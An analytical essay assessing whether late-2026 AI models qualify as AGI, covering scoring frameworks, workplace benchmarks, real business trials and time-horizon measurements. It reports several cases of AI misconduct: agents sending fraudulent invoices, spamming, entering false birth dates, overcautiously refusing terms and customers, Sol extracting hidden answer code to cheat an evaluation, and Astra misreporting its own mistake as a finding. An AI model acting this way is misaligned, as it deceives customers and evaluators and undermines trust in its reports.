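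Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a total of 100 means AGI. They left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the body. The table gives one shortened sample task for each domain, with the now outdated scores of GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
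| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying more | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover the rule for sorting cards from feedback alone | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe Napoleon's South African campaign (there wasn't one) | 4 | 4 |
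| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 4 points for vision came from recognising things and generating pictures. It scored zero for visual reasoning, such as matching a shape to a rotated copy, and zero for finding a path through a maze. In hearing, it got full marks for transcribing speech and two of the three points for its own voice, but none for rhythm, judging music or hearing the separate sounds in a word.

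The memory storage tasks all involve a delay. A user might ask the system to name a person it met yesterday, summarise the ending of a draft novel from the day before, or format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues consider memory storage perhaps the most serious gap in current systems. They also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths hide its weaknesses, such as a huge context window in place of lasting memory or web search in place of reliable recall.

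The framework describes tasks rather than setting a fixed exam, and anyone can grade a system on them with the best tests available at the time. That makes it harder for a company to raise its system's score by training on the questions, but two careful graders may well give different scores.

### What newer models would probably change

Nobody appears to have published a score for any model after GPT-5. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that Astra had not been tested directly on some of the relevant abilities.

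GPT-5 missed 43 points, and there is newer evidence about most of them. The evidence is clearest for on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost two points on finding underlying rules and one on adapting to feedback. The sample task for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards without knowing the rule and hear only whether each choice was right. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of much the same ability, and Astra's results on it suggest that Astra would earn most of these three points. The working memory score would probably rise too, because one of the tasks is working out a layout from several photographs, and models have become much better at this since GPT-5.

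Astra's hearing score depends on whether the grader tests the model alone or the whole product. Astra doesn't accept audio, so a strict grader would have to give the model zero, six points fewer than GPT-5. But GPT-5 probably got those points partly through ChatGPT's voice features. If the grader scored the whole product, with GPT-Live doing the listening and talking, the score would probably be at least as high as GPT-5's. The same choice affects the speed score. GPT-5 scored zero on seven of the ten speed tasks, which include reacting to a signal and moving a pointer. GPT-Live responds while the user is still talking, and Astra can use a mouse, but Astra's long reasoning would lower its score on tasks that people do in half a second.

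GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident but false statements. Khoja and Hiscott say it hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. They also say Anthropic's models hallucinated far less often and were already approaching the human rate in 2025. A current model's score for avoiding hallucinations may therefore depend on which company made it.

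The memory storage score is the hardest to predict, because it depends on whether the grader lets the system use notes. A product with a good note-taking harness could recall the address and probably the name. Hendrycks and colleagues might well call that a contortion, but their sample tasks include no rule against it. Even with notes, it would still be difficult to apply a user's preferences consistently "and unprompted over time". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester called Astra AGI under its own looser definition, but observed that what Astra learned in the ARC games "dies with the run".

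So the total has very likely risen, but any exact figure would be invented. The grader's decisions about notes and voice alone could change it by 16 points.

### What an average hides

Under this definition, sight, hearing, reasoning and the three kinds of memory account for 60 of the 100 points, which seems to support premise 4. But adding up points assumes that a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another, and GPT-5's scores show how much that assumption matters.

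GPT-5's ten scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. Their arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 570 ÷ 10 = 57%. Their geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. Because one score is zero, the product is zero and the geometric mean is 0%.

Now suppose GPT-5 had earned half marks for memory storage and nothing else had changed. The arithmetic mean would rise only to 62%. The geometric mean would be

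(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.57, or 57%

Gaining the ability to remember things raises the system's arithmetic mean by only five points but its geometric mean by 57. The geometric mean is too sensitive to this change, since a single point out of 10 for memory storage would have been enough to lift it from zero to 49%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, since a person's reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

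*A*(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores. The formula gives the ordinary average when *p* is 1, the geometric mean when *p* is 0, and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. Low scores count for more as *p* falls. Fourati calculates the average for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results.

By this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati worked from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is zero, because he replaced each zero score with one millionth to keep the formula working.

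He supports the 24% by pointing out that a version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to his figure than to 58%. The closeness was probably a coincidence, because the best score on ARC-AGI-2 has since risen to 95.8%, and a coherence score that high would require nearly full marks in all ten domains, including memory storage.

Still, a high overall score can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage, which would have an AGI score of 90% despite a kind of amnesia. Fourati's formula would give the same system about 38%. Neither figure would help much in deciding whether to use it for a particular job, because the amnesia hardly matters for translating a letter but matters enormously for managing a client over six months.

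Fourati's measure is also most sensitive to the scores that graders are most likely to disagree about. Half marks for memory storage would raise GPT-5 from 24% to about 57%, so counting notes as memory could more than double a system's score without any change to the system. No formula can include an ability that nobody tested, either. When Fourati applied his to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, but none of the benchmarks tested whether a model retains what it learns from one session to the next. Publishing all ten scores alongside the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, is more useful than choosing any particular average.

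### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind went further and dropped the total altogether. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose co-authors include Legg and Morris, complain that existing efforts miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

- **Perception:** taking in information through sight, sound or text.
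- **Generation:** producing speech, text or actions.
- **Attention:** concentrating on what matters while still noticing the unexpected.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** keeping information and retrieving it later.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.

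Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each require several basic faculties together. Comforting a colleague, for example, means noticing their tone of voice, remembering what happened last week and resisting the urge to joke.

The list covers several abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test only in passing or not at all. Under memory, it includes prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time. An assistant needs this to send Harlow's invoice to Leeds on Friday without a reminder. The list also includes forgetting, because the assistant should discard the old London address. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed for every faculty, but they don't count it as a faculty itself because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

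Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. Work out what share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and present the ten results as a profile.

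A profile might show, for instance, that a system reasons better than 95% of people but learns better than only 10%. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system below the median on even one faculty would struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many situations.

Few people would meet that second standard. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the actual share is higher, but surely still a minority. Few people would meet the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues either. They explain that a score of 100% represents mastery of every dimension they test, which is far more than a college degree requires. A system could therefore fall short of either standard and still have a broader range of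 abilities than most people.

The protocol is the best available design for testing AI against human abilities, but the paper profiles only three hypothetical systems, and no profile of a real one seems to have appeared since. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are particularly scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

Google DeepMind held a contest for new tests to fill these gaps and a fifth, executive functions, on Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes, with entries due by April 16 (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). One entrant explains the premise in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026): general benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning, so a high score may only mean that a model has seen something similar before.

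The contest mainly produced tests rather than findings about AI. The blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes two entrants' prize-winning benchmark of executive functions. Another entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tested metacognition in seven models by asking each the same 100 questions in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 and a small open model from Google came last with 0.30. The differences between the models are probably real, but the leaderboard has no human score, so it can't show whether 0.58 is better or worse than most people would do. The second stage of the protocol requires that comparison. All seven models are older than Astra.

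### Would one breakthrough be enough?

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott tried to estimate how hard each missing ability would be to add by sorting advances in AI into three sizes. The smallest is ordinary research and engineering. The middle size is "standard breakthroughs", such as the first reasoning models in 2024. The largest is shifts that reshape the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

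They concluded that ordinary work would probably close nearly every gap. Vision and spatial memory were already improving quickly. Hearing lagged mainly because large companies gave it low priority, since a small startup, Sesame AI, had built better voices than theirs. Models were already faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic, and costs and delays on other tasks were falling every year. Only memory storage needed a breakthrough, and a breakthrough of the usual size for the field might be enough.

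On this basis, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His forecast depends largely on progress in continual learning, because even a model that was perfect at everything else would need more than half marks for memory storage to score above 95%.

The first half of the argument has held up well where anyone has tested it. Models have come much closer to people at working out layouts, and they now solve puzzles that GPT-5 could not. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering might also bring large gains on physical events, but nobody has demonstrated any yet. Voice systems still hardly ever interrupt when they should, although that may be a matter of priorities, as Khoja and Hiscott suggest.

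The second half has less support. Fourteen months later, changing a model's weights during use is still a research project, and the largest gains in memory have come from harnesses and notes. Those gains may turn out to be the breakthrough, but if they don't, Khoja's forecast depends on something nobody has yet demonstrated in a large model, and 50% by 2028 looks somewhat optimistic.

### Do human tests work on machines?

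All of these scores rely on the assumption that a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. This is a question of construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Repeating a list of numbers backwards is a useful test for people because those who do it well also tend to reason well. A language model can reverse the list perfectly because the numbers remain in its context window, so its success tells us very little about how well it will reason.

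The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how people's abilities vary together, and machines may not follow the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is good at proofs but weak at small puzzle games, a combination that would be surprising in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which many AI abilities improved together as training used more computing power, so the abilities aren't completely unrelated. But they can improve together without depending on one another the way human abilities do. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that some psychologists dispute the theory even for people.

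In the most sweeping version of this objection, Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that Astra can't qualify as AGI because there is no stable enough definition or "measurement construct" to judge it by. In the same article, Toby Walsh thought there would probably never be a single test, because of the word "general". Walsh's point is a good argument for profiles. Johnson's goes too far, because without a valid measurement nobody can show that AGI hasn't arrived either.

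Tools create a more practical difficulty. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test whole systems, since companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use the complete product. They admit the odd consequence that a better harness makes the same model more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They propose giving people the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but means the test no longer measures unaided ability.

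The two frameworks differ most on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into working memory, storage and retrieval, as psychologists do for people, and these three domains make up 30% of the score. GPT-5 got 8 of those 30 points. Burnell and colleagues point out that the division between short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not apply to AI. They would measure only how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long. A system with good notes could therefore score badly under the first framework and well under the second.

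These objections cast more doubt on a pass than on a failure. A model can pass a human test in a way no person would, perhaps because similar questions were in its training data, so a pass is weak evidence of its other abilities. A failure is more informative if the test is fair and the harness didn't cause it. If an assistant with all its usual tools learns a procedure on Monday and can't follow it on Thursday, that is a problem for the user, whether or not the theory behind the test applies to machines.

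## Do these abilities add up to dependable work?

A job uses perception, reasoning and memory together, and a weakness in one can cause failure even when the others are strong. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real settings, put an agent named Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on setting up. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window. Once old orders drop out of it, she said, Mona "completely forgets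 what she has ordered in the past".

The agents of late 2026 can do far more of an employee's work than that, but in trials that use an employee's standard, someone still has to check and fix the results.

### What the workplace tests measure

OpenAI published these scores in September.

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival listed | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Use desktop programs through the screen | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 65.7% |
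| Agents' Last Exam | Do professional tasks from many parts of the economy | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 53.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish technical jobs by typing commands | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 37.3% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office procedures that span several programs | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 18.1% |

The OSWorld score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is not the share of tasks that Astra finished. It also covers only tasks that work without internet access.

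AutomationBench is closer to ordinary office work. Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* describes the business processes behind it as messy, with many steps that cross systems and departments. When a customer cancels an order, someone may have to change the sales record, stop the invoice and tell the warehouse, each in a different program. Astra's score is more than double Sol's, which is rapid progress, but it is still below 50%. OpenAI gives no human score for any of the four tests, so we can't tell how an experienced office worker would compare.

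In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first among newer models on 206 professional tasks, although they found it bad at software engineering. They called Claude Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Gemini 4 Neon impressive but overrated. Their tasks come from 11 fields, such as chip design, law and finance, where they expect AI to be most valuable. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but a high score on such a test is little evidence of how well a model would do most work.

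Other benchmarks don't fill the gap. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 18,797 tasks in American occupations and finds that 29 current benchmarks cover 924 of them, or about 5%. For healthcare practitioners, the benchmarks include tasks from 12 of 89 occupations. Mercor supplies experts to AI companies, so it benefits from demand for more benchmarks, but that can't explain a shortfall this large. Today's benchmarks couldn't show that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, even if it did.

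In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He points out that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### Work held to an employee's standard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The assessors marked the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the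 work on every task.

Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra had to test other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models instead of noticing its own mistake. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis.

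The result looks worse for AI than it is because Hong and her colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks leave the test once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the employee standard on the remaining tasks, and nor did four others.

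A correct answer can also be poor professional work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break worth up to $250,000. But it didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if a delay pushed the sale past about the end of August 2027, which a good accountant would have told her without being asked.

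The available figures on paid remote work predate Astra, so they are a poor guide to what it could do for a client. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article cites the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent completed 2.5% of the work and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. In June, Dunham (2026) reported in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that agents also rarely met professional standards on a new benchmark from the data company Scale AI.

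A test of separate abilities can reveal little about whether a model can finish a project. GPT-5 scored 57% on the test of ten mental abilities by Hendrycks and colleagues but completed only 1.7% of the freelance work. These figures are compatible because a client needs the whole project. If a project has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 85% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 4% of the time.

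### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial in which paying customers judged the models' work. Three models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The agent had to think of something to sell, advertise it and deliver it, and it could start other agents to share the work. The rules prohibited human help and unsolicited messages to strangers. They also required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on November 30.

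| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it hardly traded. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and asked for human help 21 times. It also read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says that conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data. The pessimism was justified, since a business that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15. But Astra had made little effort to find out, and this helped it win because the ranking was by profit.

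Fable's problem was the cost of finding customers. One of its businesses, which sold same-day funeral programmes, took in $338 from two orders, the most of any business in the trial, but also lost $503, the largest loss of the 15. Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads. Of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If 4% had bought something, with the same prices and spending, Fable would have taken in about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710 and almost broken even. So Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business is plausible.

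That calculation leaves out the cost of running the models. Andon Labs didn't publish that cost, and it may be larger than everything else. In a similar trial in September, reported in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents spent about $2,800 on running the models and only $360 on real transactions, and made no revenue in 72 hours.

Bottleneck Labs told its agents to "make as much money as possible". Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Others did very little, and one deliberately slept for more than 40 hours. Andon Labs' stricter rules prevented spam but not all dishonesty. Gemini 4 Neon, the most independent of its three models, twice entered made-up birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't have. Fable refused to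 enter a false birth date. Neither model showed both the initiative and the honesty an employer would want.

The trial was small and ran for just over three days in the Christmas season. No people ran businesses under the same rules for comparison, and few would make a profit in their first three days. Still, the results contrast sharply with those in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a vending machine business for a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, more than any other model listed in September. The simulation provides a product and customers, while the agents in the real trial had to decide what was worth selling and persuade strangers to buy it.

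Real people can also exploit an agent in ways a simulation may leave out. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran an office shop and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

### How long a task can they finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a human expert would take to do the same task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The curve can be written as

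chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the human time at which its chance of success is 50%.

The horizon has grown very quickly. It was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and nearly two hours for o3 in 2025, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls guessing in January 2026 that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models including Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

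A model with a horizon of a week may still be too unreliable for an employer to leave alone for a week. Suppose *h* is 40 hours and, for illustration, *b* is 1. The model then succeeds at 91% of four-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. Its 50% chance of completing a week-long task is good enough when someone can easily check the result and try again, but not when the task is running a payroll.

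The estimates are also imprecise because long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) expanded its collection in January to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

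Cheating makes a model's time horizon even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

Most importantly, METR's horizon comes from tasks with answers that software or a clear rule can check. Faisal reports that in November no model met the standard on work that required judgement. This fits what Epoch found in its own office, so the horizon probably overstates how long a task a model could complete as a manager or designer.

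### How small errors add up

Long jobs are difficult even for a system that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-step task. Going from 99% to 99.9% would look like a trivial gain on a benchmark, but it would turn an agent that usually fails such tasks into one that usually succeeds. Agents' ability to finish whole tasks may therefore seem to improve slowly for years and then improve quickly.

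Confident guesses are especially damaging because they look like correct answers, so later steps build on them. The firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often its response was a wrong answer rather than "I don't know". In autumn 2026 this rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

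These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't get right, so its overall error rate is lower. If a model knew 60 answers out of 100 and guessed on 59% of the rest, it would give about 24 wrong answers. At 4%, it would give one or two. Mollick writes that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. That may be true of Fable, but the model that led Kan and colleagues' professional test had the highest guessing rate of these four.

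### Don't people make mistakes too?

People also get steps wrong, but organisations still produce reliable work by using checklists, software and second opinions. An AI system can use these too. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Even a stock list might have stopped Mona from reordering what the café already had.

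Good checks can support very long chains of work, as the proof checker did when Fable 5.2 worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. Most office work has no such checker. An agent can review its own work, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. Astra, for example, mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery about other models, and it would probably have reached the same conclusion if it had checked again under the same assumption.

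Human baselines on software tasks support the argument. emptysqua.re notes that METR's human testers also failed some tasks, because they quit, got the answer wrong, or hit the eight-hour limit. METR bases a task's length only on the people who succeeded, so a model that fails half the week-long tasks isn't competing with people who never fail. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, says that starting with Claude Opus 4.5, models' success rates have fallen with task length about as gradually as people's, though the trend is noisy.

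The support is weaker for other work. Epoch's criteria describe what it expects from employees, but Hong and colleagues don't report how often an employee's first draft meets them. If that figure were 80%, a model's 65% would look much better than it does against 100%. In the business trial, the only human comparison was the typical rate at which clicks become sales, and Fable's rate was less than half of that.

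It also matters who does the checking, because OpenAI's definition requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". An autonomous system can include proof checkers, stock lists and reviewing agents, but not a person who has to find and fix its mistakes. The work Epoch tested still needs such a person.

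## Which test results would settle the question?

Even if a model's office work met Epoch's standard, people who define general intelligence by breadth or by speed of learning could reasonably ask for other evidence. In September 2026 the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950 and concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

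The direct evidence about Astra came from recent benchmarks of puzzles, mathematics, computer use and professional tasks. Astra scored 57.2% with tools on one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The evidence on two older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, came only from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed aspects of general intelligence, and there seem to be no published attempts by Astra at the coffee test, the robot student test or Nilsson's employment test.

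The AGI Society's list also covers abilities that other machines have shown. Waymo, for example, has compared its driverless cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Few AI benchmarks compare machines with people so directly, but the result doesn't count towards Astra because it comes from a different system, one built for driving.

### The older proposals

In the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the machine. The judge can ask about anything, so developers can't prepare for a fixed set of questions. But a machine passes by seeming human, so it may have to hide abilities that people lack, such as doing long multiplication instantly. GPT-4.5's success in 2025 shows that a model can pass for a person in a conversation, but not that it would remember the conversation weeks later.

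A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something its designers can't explain from its design. The test is meant to detect originality, but the result depends on how well the designers understand their machine. Nobody can trace in detail how a large language model writes a particular poem, so even a bad poem might pass.

The coffee test requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that people often attribute it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It tests sight, movement and common sense about kitchens together, which most benchmarks don't. However, a robot that had practised only coffee-making in thousands of kitchens might pass without having general intelligence.

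Ben Goertzel proposed the robot student test, in which a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as everyone else and earns a degree. This was a good test of learning when machines had very little prior knowledge. Today's models are already trained on most of an undergraduate syllabus, so a degree would be weak evidence of what they learned in class. The test would work better with an invented subject, such as the grammar and history of a fictional country.

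Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggested in 2005 testing AI on the jobs people are paid to do and measuring progress by the share it could do acceptably. His employment test comes closest to the definition of general intelligence in OpenAI's charter. A high enough share would persuade many sceptics, but nobody has a practical way to measure it, because current benchmarks cover only about 5% of the tasks in American occupations.

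### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a more specific test. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would have to be about 91% confident (20,000 ÷ 22,000) for the bet to make financial sense. In early 2025, however, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

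A panel of judges will decide, which may take months. Several systems can share the tasks, though not ten completely separate ones. Developers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

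According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On the day Astra came out, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The judges don't seem to have ruled on any task since, so the last column below is an estimate.

| Task | Most relevant evidence by December 2026 | Likely verdict today |
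|---|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film, including its plot twists and jokes | Some Gemini models accept video with sound, but no trial on whole new films seems to exist | Unclear |
| Understand a new novel beyond its literal text | A novel fits easily in Astra's context window, and Astra is very good at finding details in long inputs | Probable pass |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | Models can look up sources, but some still guess often when they don't know | Unclear |
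| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's own tools | Partly shown |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Software can check whether a case exists, but a brief must also persuade | Unclear |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | Models finish some week-long software tasks, but not reliably | Probable fail |
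| Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | No convincing example | Probable fail |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help | No convincing example | Probable fail |
| Make Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help | An internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof | Arguable |
| Turn written proofs into a form that software can check | Astra did this for Navier–Stokes, and Claude Fable 5.2 for Fermat's Last Theorem | Probable pass |

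The evidence is strongest for proof translation. Marcus wrote before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof and before Fable 5.2 existed, so his remark is probably out of date, at least on this task. A clarification to the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would get all 20 only about 36% of the time, so even a very good system might need more than one attempt.

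The video game task is less settled. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, but people have been writing guides to that game for two decades, and the model may have learned from them. ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence of learning something new, but its games are turn-based, and "almost any new video game" would include real-time games.

The word "bug-free" makes the programming task very strict. If a model makes an average of one mistake per 10,000 lines, each independent of the others, it has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 lines without one. To succeed 90% of the time, it could average only one mistake per 95,000 lines or so. Testing would catch many mistakes, but few human programmers would pass unaided either.

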